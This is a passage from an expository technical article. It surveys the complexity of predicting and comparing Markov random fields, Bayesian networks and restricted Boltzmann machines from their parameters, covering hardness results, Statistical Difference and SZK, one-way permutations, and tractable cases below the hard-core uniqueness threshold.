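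A small change to the circuit makes one prediction enough to decide satisfiability. Given any circuit C, add an input bit b and 20 further bits that C ignores. Let the new circuit output 1 if b = 1 and C is satisfied, or if all the inputs, including b, are 0. If C is unsatisfiable, the new circuit's only satisfying input has b = 0. If C is satisfiable, each of its satisfying inputs gives $2^{20}$ satisfying inputs with b = 1, one for each setting of the extra bits, while only one satisfying input has b = 0. The bit b is then 1 in at least 99.9999% of the satisfying inputs. In the Markov random field for the new circuit, the node for b is therefore almost always 1 if C is satisfiable and almost always 0 if it isn't.

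### Comparing two models

Because predicting one bit is hard, comparing two models is hard too. Bogdanov and colleagues call the promise problem introduced earlier DIST. Its answer is yes if the distance between the models is at most 1/3 and no if it is at least 2/3. They prove (Theorem 1) that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for DIST would imply P = NP, and a randomised one would imply NP = RP. This holds even if every node takes only the values 0 and 1 and has at most three neighbours.

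To prove it, they take a circuit C that satisfies the promise of CKTDIST and build the matching model M. They compare M with a trivial model M′ in which the node v for x₁ is always 1. M′ has a single edge, whose table gives weight 1 to the state in which both nodes are 1 and weight 0 to the other three. Only v is visible.

If x₁ = 1 in all satisfying inputs of C, v is almost always 1 in both models, and the distance between them is at most $2^{-n}$. This is below 1/3 once C has at least two inputs, so the answer to DIST is yes. If x₁ = 0 in all satisfying inputs, v is almost always 0 in M and always 1 in M′. The distance is then at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is above 2/3, and the answer is no. An algorithm for DIST therefore solves CKTDIST with one call. (The printed proof interchanges the labels YES and NO, which does not affect the theorem.)

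The limits of 1/3 and 2/3 understate the result, because the models in the proof are either almost identical or almost completely different. Also, only one of the two models needs to be complicated. M′ always gives the same output, which a reader can see from its four weights, but it is still hard to tell whether M behaves in the same way.

### If NP equalled RP

In an appendix, Bogdanov and colleagues prove the converse. If NP = RP, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves DIST for any fixed limit on the number of neighbours. They translate the weights of a model back into a circuit. If all weights are whole numbers, the circuit takes a state x and a positive whole number for each edge, and outputs 1 if none of these numbers exceeds the weight of x on the corresponding edge.

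Each edge allows as many numbers as its weight under x, which is 0, 1 or 2. The number of satisfying inputs that contain x is therefore the product of these weights, which is the unnormalised weight of x. If we choose a satisfying input uniformly at random and discard the edge numbers, the remaining state follows the model's distribution exactly.

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved that if NP = RP, a randomised algorithm can efficiently choose satisfying inputs of any circuit almost uniformly. The same algorithm would then sample from any Markov random field. To solve DIST, one builds such a sampler for each model, accurate to within 1/100. If the models are at most 1/3 apart, their samplers are less than 0.36 apart, and if the models are at least 2/3 apart, their samplers are more than 0.64 apart. (The appendix allows an error of 1/9 and counts it for only one of the samplers. Using 1/100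 for both corrects this.) Deciding whether the samplers are close or far apart in this sense is a problem in the class AM, which would equal BPP if NP = RP.

A fast algorithm for DIST therefore exists if and only if NP = RP. Approximation is easier than exact calculation in this respect. Goldreich cites a theorem that estimating the number of solutions to an NP problem to within a small relative error is no harder for randomised algorithms than deciding satisfiability. Exact counting is #P-hard, and according to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an algorithm with access to exact counts could efficiently solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that includes NP.

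### Earlier results for Bayesian networks

Researchers had already proved similar theorems for Bayesian networks. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* recounts that Cooper proved exact inference NP-hard in 1990, and that Dagum and Luby showed three years later that estimating a conditional probability is also NP-hard, with either an additive or a relative error. The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* states that the later result covers any additive error below 0.5, the same limit as for the node above. Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* extended the hardness results to more restricted cases. For example, counting satisfying inputs is intractable even for monotone formulas, which contain no negations and are trivial to satisfy.

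The hardness of additive estimates in a Bayesian network depends on evidence, meaning nodes whose values the solver must take as given. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes a common argument that uses forward sampling when there is no evidence. Forward sampling draws a value for each node after its parents, using the probabilities in the node's table. Repeated draws give a good additive estimate of any node's probability. With evidence, one can discard the samples that contradict it, but if the evidence has probability $2^{-100}$, almost none remain. *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) also notes that deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold falls into the same complexity class with and without evidence, but the version with evidence is harder to approximate. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum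 and Luby, 1997) states that one evidence node is enough to make additive estimation NP-hard.

Predicting one bit of a Markov random field is hard even without any evidence. A Bayesian network can easily represent a circuit with random input bits, and prediction becomes hard when the evidence fixes the circuit's output to 1. The construction for Markov random fields builds this condition into the graph.

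The hardness for Bayesian networks also depends on conditional probabilities very close to 0. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* reports that Dagum and Luby found an efficient randomised algorithm for networks without such extreme probabilities. The algorithm requires the ratio between the largest and smallest probabilities of a node's value, taken over the possible values of its parents, to be at most polynomial in the size of the network. Extreme probabilities make the network nearly deterministic, which allows it to imitate a logic circuit.

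### Restricted Boltzmann machines

Many weights in the hard Markov random fields built from circuits also take the extreme value 0, and the graphs copy the wiring of a circuit. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), by contrast, has only positive weights, and its edges run only between one visible and one hidden layer of nodes. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate* (Long and Servedio, 2010) studied RBMs at a time when researchers were using them as components in training deep neural networks.

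An RBM with n visible nodes x and m hidden nodes h, all with values −1 or +1, gives the visible output x the probability

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{h\in\{-1,1\}^m} e^{\,h^{T}Ax + a^{T}h + b^{T}x}.$$

The matrix A contains one coupling for each pair of a hidden and a visible node, and the vectors a and b contain a bias for each node. The couplings and biases work as in the Ising model of the previous section.

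The sum over hidden states has $2^m$ terms, but it is easy to compute. Once the visible nodes have fixed values, the hidden nodes no longer influence one another, and the sum becomes a product with one factor per hidden node. Without biases, it is

$$\sum_{h} e^{\,h^{T}Ax} = \prod_{i=1}^{m}\left(e^{(Ax)_i} + e^{-(Ax)_i}\right).$$

For an RBM with 300 hidden nodes, computing the unnormalised weight of a visible output therefore takes 300 factors instead of $2^{300}$ terms. This weight is easy to compute for any visible output, so only Z remains to be computed.

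Long and Servedio prove that Z alone is enough to make the problem hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate P(x) to within a factor of $e^{Kn}$ from an RBM's parameters and an output x, however large the constant K. For n = 100 visible nodes and K = 1, this factor is about $3 \times 10^{43}$, while the model has only about $10^{30}$ possible outputs. The result holds even if the RBM has at most n hidden nodes and no parameter exceeds ψ(n), where ψ can be any function that grows faster than n, such as $n^{1.1}$.

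The proof begins with the largest value that $h^{T}Ax$ can reach for any choice of signs in h and x. Long and Servedio call this the pseudo-cut-norm of the matrix and write it as ‖A‖. As an example, consider two hidden and two visible nodes with the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Three couplings favour agreement and one favours disagreement, and no state satisfies all four. The best states satisfy three and violate one, so ‖A‖ = 3 − 1 = 2. Alon and Naor proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, approximating ‖A‖ to within a factor of 1 + ε is NP-hard for large matrices.

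The weight of the most probable state in an RBM without biases is $e^{‖A‖}$. With n visible and n hidden nodes there are $4^n$ states, none heavier than that one, so

$$e^{‖A‖} \le Z \le 4^n e^{‖A‖}.$$

Multiplying the example matrix by 10 raises its pseudo-cut-norm to 20. Eight of the 16 states have weight $e^{20}$ and the other eight have weight $e^{-20}$, so Z is almost exactly $8e^{20}$.

Scaling a matrix scales its pseudo-cut-norm by the same factor. Long and Servedio use this to derive from Alon and Naor's theorem that, for some constant α > 0, it is hard to tell whether ‖A‖ is greater than ψ(n) or at most (1 − α)ψ(n). Anyone who could do so for every matrix could take a given matrix and estimate its norm by testing multiples of the matrix. In the first case, Z is greater than $e^{\psi(n)}$. In the second, it is at most $4^n e^{(1-\alpha)\psi(n)}$. These bounds differ by a factor of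 $e^{\alpha\psi(n)}/4^n$, and a sufficiently accurate estimate of Z would reveal which case holds.

The ratio becomes large only if αψ(n) outgrows n ln 4, or about 1.39n, so the parameters must be allowed to grow faster than n. With ψ(n) = n² and α = 0.01, for example, the ratio exceeds 1 from n = 139 and then grows very quickly. The circuit construction solves the same problem with long cycles, which make each complete evaluation outweigh all the incomplete ones together.

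In an RBM, P(x) is a known number divided by Z, so a good estimate of any one output's probability gives an equally good estimate of Z, and then of every other output's probability. Long and Servedio therefore prove the stronger result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always produce even one output of its own choice along with a correct estimate of that output's probability.

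Prediction can therefore be hard without zero weights and without a graph that copies a circuit, although the complexity may just be in the matrix instead. A coupling of 0 acts like a missing edge, so a pattern of couplings can describe a complicated graph. The parameters can also be extreme. In an RBM with 100 visible nodes, a bound that grows faster than n permits couplings of 100. Such a coupling gives agreement between two nodes $e^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{86}$, times the weight of disagreement. Long and Servedio suggest that real RBMs may work well because their parameters tend to be smaller than this, and they cite an analysis by Bengio and Delalleau that seems consistent with that explanation.

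### Turning samples into a count

Long and Servedio show that it is also hard to turn an RBM's parameters into a sampler. Unless RP = NP, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can convert the parameters of every RBM into a small circuit whose output distribution is within total variation distance 1/12 of the RBM's. The same limits on hidden nodes and parameters apply.

Their proof adapts an argument by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, who showed that approximate counting and almost uniform sampling are equally hard for many sets. Suppose we can sample from a set of n-bit strings and want to know its size. We draw many strings and record the more common value of the first bit and the share of strings that have it. We then sample only from strings with that value and do the same for the next bit. After n rounds, a single string remains. The product of the n shares is the probability of this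 string, and since all strings in the set are equally likely, the size of the set is one divided by that product.

The three-node path a – b – c, which has five independent sets, shows how this works. Node a is 0 in 3/5 of them. Among these, b is 0 in 2/3, and among those with a = b = 0, c is 0 in 1/2. The product 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 is 1/5, so there are five independent sets. Errors in the estimated shares compound, but if each of 300 shares is accurate to 0.01%, the result is still accurate to about 3%.

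The method also works in reverse. If we know that three of the independent sets have a = 0 and two have a = 1, we can produce a uniform sample by choosing a = 0 with probability 3/5, then choosing b from the counts that remain, and so on. Even approximate counting of independent sets is hard. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore conclude that, unless NP = RP, some Markov random fields with a fixed limit on the number of neighbours per node cannot be sampled efficiently from their parameters, even when every node is visible.

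For an RBM, each round needs a model with some visible nodes fixed. Long and Servedio fix a node at +1 by connecting it to an extra hidden node and setting both the coupling and the hidden node's bias to a large number M. The extra node then contributes a factor of about $e^{2M}$ if the visible node is +1, but only 2 if it is −1. With M large enough, the visible node is almost certain to be +1, and the rest of the model behaves almost exactly as the original would given that value. Reversing the sign of the coupling fixes the node at −1. The extra nodes and large parameters exceed the theorem's limits, but those limits grow with n, so they can be raised far enough by adding visible nodes without couplings.

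With 100 visible nodes, the procedure draws about 4,000 samples in each of its 100 rounds. The sampler, the finite number of samples and the fixing of earlier nodes each introduce an error of at most 1/12, so each estimated share is within 1/4 of the true one. The more common value has an estimated share of at least 1/2, so this estimate is within a factor of 2 of the true share. Over n rounds, the estimated probability of the final string is within a factor of $2^n$ of the true probability.

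If the string's probability is estimated to within a factor of $2^n$, dividing its known unnormalised weight by that estimate gives Z to within the same factor. Estimating Z even that roughly is NP-hard, so an efficient way to build samplers from parameters would imply RP = NP.

The samples are used only to estimate how often the next visible node is +1. An algorithm that estimated the marginal of any one visible node to within 1/6 could replace them, because its error of at most 1/6 plus the 1/12 from fixing earlier nodes again gives 1/4. Predicting a single output bit from the parameters is therefore NP-hard for RBMs too.

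## What changes if the model can be run?

Suppose that someone has the parameters of a Markov random field and also a sampler, a program that quickly produces independent draws of the visible nodes. Predicting one node is then a matter of counting. If the node is 1 with probability p, and the share of 1s in N draws is $\hat p$, Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\bigl(\lvert\hat p - p\rvert \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

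For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,500 draws. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number is enough for 300 nodes or 32 million. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many draws.

In the models used to prove the one-bit theorem, the visible node almost always takes the same value, so one draw is enough to predict it. A fast method for sampling every such model from its parameters would therefore solve CKTDIST, so no such method exists unless NP = RP. Even a poor sampler would be enough. If its output distribution were within total variation distance 1/4 of the model's, each draw would show the usual value with a probability of almost 3/4, and the majority of 100 draws would almost certainly be right.

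The parameters of a Markov random field don't include a procedure for running it. A common approach, Gibbs sampling, starts from some state and repeatedly redraws one node at a time, given the current values of its neighbours. This fails on the 120-node model of "x₁ AND x₂". If all nodes start at 0, the two cycle neighbours of any node are 0, and the inner weight prevents it from differing from them. Every redraw therefore returns 0, and the procedure outputs (0,0) forever, although the model gives that output a probability of only $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Redrawing a whole group at once is better, but a group that is on then switches off only about once in 17 million redraws. For a circuit with s gates, the average wait is about $2^{8s}$ redraws.

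### Rare outputs

Some questions stay hard even with a perfect sampler. If an event has probability one in a million, the chance of missing it in N draws is $(1-10^{-6})^N$, which falls to 5% at about 3 million draws. One sighting is not enough to tell how common the event is. Estimating its probability to within 10% of the true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 million draws. For an event with probability $10^{-20}$, a 95% chance of seeing it even once requires about $3 \times 10^{20}$ draws, or 9.5 million years at a million draws per second.

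*Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2021) shows that no method can efficiently estimate probabilities to within a constant factor in general, even with the parameters as well as samples, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The proof treats a Boolean circuit with $n$ random input bits as a Bayesian network in which each node has at most two parents. Sampling this network is easy, since it only takes $n$ coin tosses and an evaluation of the gates. The output bit is 1 with probability at least $2^{-n}$ if some input satisfies the circuit, and is never 1 otherwise. Anyone who could estimate this probability to within a constant factor, however large, could tell zero from non-zero and so determine whether the circuit is satisfiable.

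The argument also works for Markov random fields, with a small change to the circuit construction. If we keep the settings of the output gate in which the output is 0, the model represents a uniformly random input together with the circuit's evaluation of it. Someone who knows the circuit can sample this model almost perfectly by choosing an input at random and turning on the matching groups. We assume that the circuit ends in an AND gate, so that only one setting of the output gate has output 1, and we make a node from that setting's group visible. If the circuit is satisfiable, this node is 1 with probability at least about $2^{-n}$. Otherwise it can be 1 only in an incomplete state, and the earlier bound on the weight of these states limits the probability to $2^{-4s-n}$.

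If a circuit has 100 binary inputs and only one assignment satisfies it, zero is an excellent additive estimate of the probability that a random assignment does, and sampling would need about $4 \times 10^{30}$ draws to show that the probability is not zero. The theorem concerns all circuits, so it does not settle whether rare probabilities can be estimated from the structure of particular networks, such as trained ones.

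### Small differences between two models

Feng and colleagues prove a stronger hardness result for comparing two models, in a setting where sampling is known to be easy. They use the hard-core model, a Markov random field over the independent sets of a graph. Each node v in the set multiplies the set's weight by a number $\lambda_v$. The three-node path a – b – c is a hard-core model in which every λ is 1.

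Earlier work had found efficient algorithms for sampling these models and for approximating Z when every λ is below a threshold by some fixed margin. The threshold depends on the largest number of neighbours, Δ, that any node has:

$$\lambda_c(\Delta) = \frac{(\Delta-1)^{\Delta-1}}{(\Delta-2)^{\Delta}}.$$

For Δ = 3 the threshold is 4, so λ = 1 is well below it. Feng and colleagues say that a model with λ below the threshold satisfies the uniqueness condition.

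In their Theorem 11, the input is two hard-core models on the same graph, both of which satisfy the condition, and only one node is visible. Estimating the distance between the two models on that node is #P-hard. It stays #P-hard if the estimate may be wrong by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of nodes, such as 90,000 for 300 nodes. (The sentence that introduces the theorem describes sampling and approximate counting as "intractable" under the condition, but the abstract and the result itself require "tractable".)

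The proof uses these rough estimates to count independent sets exactly. As with the three-node path earlier, 1/Z is a product of n factors, one for each node of the graph. Each factor is the probability that a node is out of the set, given that all earlier nodes are out. Z is at most $2^n$, so if each factor has a relative error of at most $4^{-n}$, the resulting estimate of Z is off by less than 0.01 for all but very small graphs. Because Z is a whole number, rounding the estimate gives it exactly.

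To find a factor this precisely, Feng and colleagues delete the earlier nodes and compare the remaining model with a trivial one. In the trivial model, λ is 0 for every node except the one in question, which belongs to the set with a probability α we choose. If that node belongs to the set with probability q in the remaining model, the distance between the two models on this node is |q − α|.

The search starts at α = 1/2. The true value q can't be larger than this, because removing the node from an independent set always leaves another independent set. Suppose a program estimates the distance between α and q to within a factor of F. Dividing its estimate by F gives a number between $1/F^2$ of the true distance and the full distance. We can therefore lower α by this number without going below q, then repeat with a new estimate. Each round reduces the distance by at least the fraction $1/F^2$.

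For the middle node of the path, q is 1/5 and the gap starts at 0.3. With F = 2, the first estimate can be anything from 0.15 to 0.6, so the first step lowers α by between 0.075 and 0.3. Even if the program always gives the least helpful answer, the gap shrinks by a quarter in each round and is below $10^{-13}$ after 100 rounds. In general, $50nF^2$ rounds bring it below $2^{-40n}$, which is more than precise enough. Subtracting q from 1 gives the factor. (The printed proof uses one symbol for both of these probabilities, which does not affect the result.)

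The method works because an estimate with a relative error becomes more precise as the gap closes. Samples don't have this property, so detecting a gap of $2^{-n}$ between two probabilities near 1/2 takes on the order of $4^n$ draws.

With additive error the same comparison is easy. Feng and colleagues' Theorem 13 gives an algorithm that estimates the distance to within ε on any chosen set of visible nodes, with probability at least 2/3, if both models satisfy the uniqueness condition. Its running time grows roughly as $\Delta n^2/\varepsilon^4$. For one visible node, it would be enough to sample both models and compare the frequencies. For many visible nodes, we can write the distance as an average over draws from the first model:

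$$d(\mu,\nu) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\right).$$

For example, in the earlier comparison of two models with visible end nodes, the output (0,0) has probability 0.40 in the first model and 0.25 in the second, so it contributes 1 − 0.25/0.40 = 0.375 whenever it comes up. The other three outputs are more likely in the second model and contribute nothing. The average contribution is 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15, the distance found before. Since every contribution is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound applies again, and about 18,500 draws give the average to within 0.01.

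Calculating each contribution requires the probability of a complete visible output under both models. In a hard-core model, fixing the visible nodes leaves a smaller hard-core model on the hidden ones. Each visible node in the set removes its hidden neighbours from this smaller model, and the other visible nodes have no further effect. The smaller model also satisfies the uniqueness condition, so approximate counting can estimate the probability.

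The hardness comes from hidden nodes. If every node is visible, an efficient algorithm exists for relative error too, under the same condition. But Feng and colleagues show that the problem becomes #P-hard again if, for example, 1,000 of a million nodes are hidden. Their proof adds many visible nodes that are always 0, so it doesn't show that hiding 0.1% of the nodes in an ordinary model makes comparison hard. The distances that make the problem hard are also exponentially small, and running two of these models is enough to find out whether they differ noticeably.

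### Comparing long outputs

When the visible output is long and the models are more general, two models can be hard to compare even if they differ greatly. Samples can show how often an event occurs, but someone first has to choose an event that separates the models. Suppose one model draws uniformly from all 100-bit strings, while another draws uniformly from a quarter of them, selected by a complicated rule. The distance between the models is 3/4, but a million draws from each would almost certainly contain no repeated strings, and both lists might look equally random to anyone who didn't know the rule.

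Someone who has the sampler's code as well as its outputs might be able to find the rule. Sahai and Vadhan (2003), in *A complete problem for statistical zero knowledge*, study this problem under the name Statistical Difference. Given two circuits that turn random bits into outputs, the task is to decide whether their output distributions are close or far apart, usually with the same limits of 1/3 and 2/3 as in DIST.

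They prove that Statistical Difference is complete for statistical zero knowledge (SZK), meaning that it is in SZK and every other problem in SZK reduces to it. SZK contains the promise problems for which a powerful prover can convince a verifier that the answer is yes by exchanging messages that reveal almost nothing else. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give graph isomorphism, deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, as an example of a hard problem in SZK. Complexity theorists believe that some problems in SZK have no efficient randomised algorithm.

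A prover can use a simple protocol to demonstrate that the output distributions of two circuits are far apart. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a circuit, runs it, and shows the output to the prover, who must name the circuit. A prover with unlimited computing power is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the distance between the distributions. This is at least 5/6 if d is at least 2/3, and at most 2/3 if d is at most 1/3, so repeated rounds show which case holds. A correct answer contains only the name of the circuit, which the verifier already knew.

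The limits of 1/3 and 2/3 are partly arbitrary. In *Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime*, Berman, Degwekar and colleagues (2019) replace them with general limits β and α. They prove that, apart from extreme values, the problem is complete for SZK whenever α² exceeds β by at least an inverse polynomial in the output length. This covers the usual limits, since (2/3)² = 4/9 is greater than 1/3, but not β = 0.5 and α = 0.6. For limits like these, they could not show that the problem belongs to SZK, but they placed it in AM ∩ coAM, which complexity theorists believe is only slightly larger. For problems in this class, a prover can convince a verifier of the correct answer, whether yes or no, in a few rounds.

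Knowing how to sample from two Markov random fields therefore makes them easier to compare, though the problem is probably still hard. Without a sampler, deciding whether they are close is NP-hard. With sampling circuits for both, the problem is in SZK and is probably not NP-hard. If every NP problem could be translated directly into a single instance of Statistical Difference with the same answer, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a lower level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

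Bhattacharyya and colleagues use Statistical Difference to show that a sampler can't always be turned into an evaluator, a program that computes the probability of any given output. Their evaluators need only be accurate to within a small relative error for some distribution close to the true one. Given such evaluators for two sampling circuits, averaging over samples, as in the formula above, would estimate the distance between the circuits' output distributions. An efficient method for producing these evaluators for every circuit would therefore give every problem in SZK an efficient randomised algorithm. The hard-core models of Theorem 13 avoid this obstacle because approximate counting provides the probabilities.

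### A sampler that nobody can find

In Statistical Difference, the solver receives the sampling circuits. Assuming only that a small sampling circuit exists is much weaker. In the one-bit theorem, either a circuit that always outputs 1 or one that always outputs 0 imitates the visible node to within $2^{-n}$. Every such model therefore has a tiny sampler, but deciding which of the two circuits is correct is NP-hard. Bogdanov and colleagues make the same distinction in their problem EFFSAMP, which promises that small sampling circuits exist without supplying them.

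These theorems concern the worst case. If one-way permutations exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, the circuit lemma also gives models whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parameters in almost every case, although Bogdanov and colleagues don't give this example. A permutation f of the n-bit strings maps exactly one string x to each string y. It is one-way if it is easy to compute but every efficient algorithm fails to recover x from f(x) for all but a negligible share of strings x. Nobody has proved that one-way permutations exist, and a proof would imply that P differs from NP.

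A well-known candidate is the RSA function, on which a widely used encryption system depends. In one version, f(x) is the remainder when x³ is divided by N, where N is the product of two secret primes of a suitable form. For N = 33, f(8) is 17, because 8³ = 512 = 15 × 33 + 17. Finding 8 from 17 takes at most 33 attempts here. For an N with 600 digits, anyone can still compute f, but no known algorithm can reverse it for typical values in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer without the primes. (RSA permutes the numbers below N rather than all strings of a given length, so a circuit that uses it must also reject inputs of N or more.)

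For a chosen string y, let the circuit output 1 only if f(x) = y. Exactly one input x satisfies the circuit, so the matching Markov random field shows x on its visible nodes with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$. The field's weights are easy to compute from f and y, but predicting its output from the weights requires finding x, which means inverting f. If y is random, every efficient method fails except with negligible probability.

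There are two ways to build such a model. Alice picks a random x, computes y = f(x), and builds the model from y. She knows what it will output and has a sampler, a program that prints x. Bob picks y at random and builds his model without learning x. A sampler of the same size exists for his model, but he can't find it. Since f is a permutation, y is uniformly random in both cases. The weights of the two models therefore have exactly the same distribution, so nobody can tell from the weights whether their author knows what the model does.

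A single draw from either model would reveal x, so anyone with a working sampler avoids the difficulty. Without one, some bits of x may still be easy to predict, depending on f. But a method that predicted all the bits with few enough errors would recover x. For 300-bit strings, every efficient method must therefore get at least one bit wrong for at least roughly one in 300 strings y.

The same permutation also gives a model for which we can learn something from the parameters that we can't learn by running it. If we keep the settings in which the circuit outputs 0, as in the section on rare outputs, the model represents a random x and shows whether f(x) = y. Anyone can sample it by choosing a random x and computing f(x). With n = 100, someone who recovers the circuit from the weights and knows that f is a permutation can conclude that the output node is 1 with probability almost exactly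 $2^{-100}$. We would need about $4 \times 10^{30}$ draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1, and finding an input that produces one means inverting f.

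## For which models do the parameters reveal the behaviour?

Many families of Markov random fields are easy to predict from their parameters. In each, some property of the graph or the weights makes the long sum for Z unnecessary, and someone who has the parameters can usually test for that property.

### Summing one node at a time

On a chain, the sum over all states breaks into small sums. Suppose four nodes form the chain a – b – c – d, neighbours cannot both be 1, and we want the probability that a is 1. Node d appears only in the table on the edge c–d, so we can sum over d first and record one total for each value of c. We then use these totals to sum over c, and continue along the chain until only a remains.

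| Node summed out | Total if the next node is 0 | Total if the next node is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| c | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| b | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |

The last row gives the totals for a, so Z = 5 + 3 = 8 and a is 1 with probability 3/8, as we found by listing the states. With other edge tables, each total becomes a weighted sum. On a tree, we start at the leaves and multiply the totals from all branches that meet at a node.

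Graphs with cycles need larger groups of nodes. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard tree decomposition, which covers the graph with overlapping sets of nodes and arranges them in a tree. The two ends of every edge must appear together in at least one set, and the sets that contain any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width is the size of the largest set minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition. A tree has treewidth 1, a cycle has 2, and a square grid with k nodes on each side has k.

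Variable elimination keeps a total for every combination of values of the nodes in each set of a tree decomposition. For n two-valued nodes and a decomposition of width w, it takes roughly $n \cdot 2^w$ steps, which is polynomial in n if w grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A 17 × 17 grid needs about 38 million steps, while a 100 × 100 grid needs about $10^{34}$.

Variable elimination is exact and works for any weights, including zeros. The 120-node model of "x₁ AND x₂" consists of five cycles joined in a row by single edges, so its treewidth is 2 and the method predicts its behaviour almost instantly despite its $2^{120}$ states. Only circuits with more tangled wiring can give hard models.

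Some models with large treewidth still allow an exact answer. Kasteleyn and Fisher reduced the partition function of planar Ising models to determinants, which are easy to compute (recounted in Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024, *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance*). A planar graph, such as a grid of any size, can be drawn on a page without crossing edges. The method needs a model without biases.

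### When distant nodes stop mattering

In a hard-core model, where each node in the independent set multiplies the weight by λ, we can often ignore most of the graph. To see why, let R be the ratio between a tree's total weight with its root in the set and its total weight with the root out. If the root is in, its children must all be out. If it is out, they are free. The ratio therefore follows from the ratios $R_1, \dots, R_d$ of the branches below it:

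$$R = \lambda\prod_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{1+R_j}.$$

The root is in the set with probability R/(1 + R). In the chain above, the ratios for c, b and a are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5.

In a deep tree where each node has two children, we can fix all the bottom nodes to be in the set, or all of them to be out, and check whether this affects the root. With λ = 1 and ten levels, the root's probability of being in the set is 0.322 in one case and 0.315 in the other. With twenty levels, the two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001. With λ = 6, however, they settle near 0.21 and 0.79 as the tree gets deeper, so the bottom nodes still affect the root.

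The change happens at λ = 4. For the bottom of the tree to keep its influence, the ratios must alternate between two values x and y from level to level, so that $x = \lambda/(1+y)^2$ and $y = \lambda/(1+x)^2$. If x and y differ, these equations give xy = 1 and

$$x^2 - (\lambda - 2)x + 1 = 0,$$

which has two different positive solutions only if λ is greater than 4. This is the value at Δ = 3 of the threshold from the previous section, $\lambda_c(\Delta) = (\Delta-1)^{\Delta-1}/(\Delta-2)^{\Delta}$. The threshold falls as the number of neighbours grows:

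| Largest number of neighbours, Δ | Threshold λc(Δ) | Approximately counting independent sets (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | feasible |
| 4 | 1.69 | feasible |
| 5 | 1.05 | feasible |
| 6 | 0.76 | hard |
| 10 | 0.36 | hard |

"Uniqueness" means that the weights determine a single distribution on the infinite tree in which every node has Δ neighbours. This holds below the threshold, but above it the weights allow several distributions, depending on the conditions imposed infinitely far away.

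Weitz (2006), in *Counting independent sets up to the tree threshold*, used this fact about trees to design an algorithm for all graphs. The algorithm is deterministic and works for every λ below λc(Δ). The previous general bound was λ ≤ 2/(Δ − 2), which covers λ = 1 only up to Δ = 4.

It starts by unfolding the graph into a tree. The root is the node r whose probability we want, and each branch follows a walk from r that stops if it returns to a node it has already visited. The branch then ends in a copy of that node with a fixed value. The lecture notes *Approximate Counting and Mixing Time of Markov Chains* give the rule for choosing this value. We number the graph's nodes, and the copy is in the set if the walk left the repeated node through a lower-numbered neighbour than the one it returned through. Otherwise, the copy is out of the set.

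In a triangle a, b, c with λ = 1, for example, one walk from a goes to b, then c, then back to a. It left through b, which comes before c, so the final copy of a is in the set. This forces c out, so c has ratio 0 and b has ratio 1. The other walk goes from a to c to b and back, and its final copy of a is out. Here b has ratio 1 and c has ratio 1/2. The ratio at the root is therefore

$$R = \frac{1}{(1+1)\left(1+\tfrac12\right)} = \frac13,$$

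which gives a probability of 1/4. This is correct, because the triangle has four independent sets (the empty set and the three single nodes) and a belongs to one of them.

The tree always gives the exact probability, but it can be exponentially large. Below the threshold, we can cut it off at a moderate depth. The notes *Correlation Decay* explain that if influence fades with distance on the regular tree, it fades at least as fast on every graph with the same maximum degree. With three neighbours per node and λ = 1, around twenty levels are enough to find a node's probability to about three decimal places. The truncated tree has at most about three million nodes, however large the graph is.

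To estimate Z, we multiply the probabilities of n nodes, as before, so each must be accurate to a relative error of about ε/n. The tree's depth only has to grow with the logarithm of n/ε, so the tree stays polynomial in size if Δ is fixed.

Gibbs sampling, which failed on the circuit models, also works in this region. Feng and colleagues cite proofs that it takes about Δn log(n/ε) steps for models a fixed margin below the threshold. *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2024) extends efficient sampling to models at the threshold.

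### Hardness above the threshold

Sly's *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2010) proved that approximating Z becomes hard just above λc(Δ), unless NP = RP. *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs*, by Sly and Sun, extended this to every λ above the threshold, as did independent work by Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda. Every node in these models has the same number of neighbours and the same λ, so the difficulty comes only from how the graph is connected. Sly and Sun also showed that estimating Z even to within a factor of $e^{cn}$ is NP-hard, for some constant c > 0 that depends on the degree and λ.

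The proofs use the alternating pattern that λ = 6 produced on the tree. The basic component is a large random graph whose edges run only between its two sides. Above the threshold, a typical independent set takes clearly more nodes from one side than from the other, so the component acts as a switch with two positions. It serves the same purpose as the weighted cycles in the circuit construction, which are either on or off.

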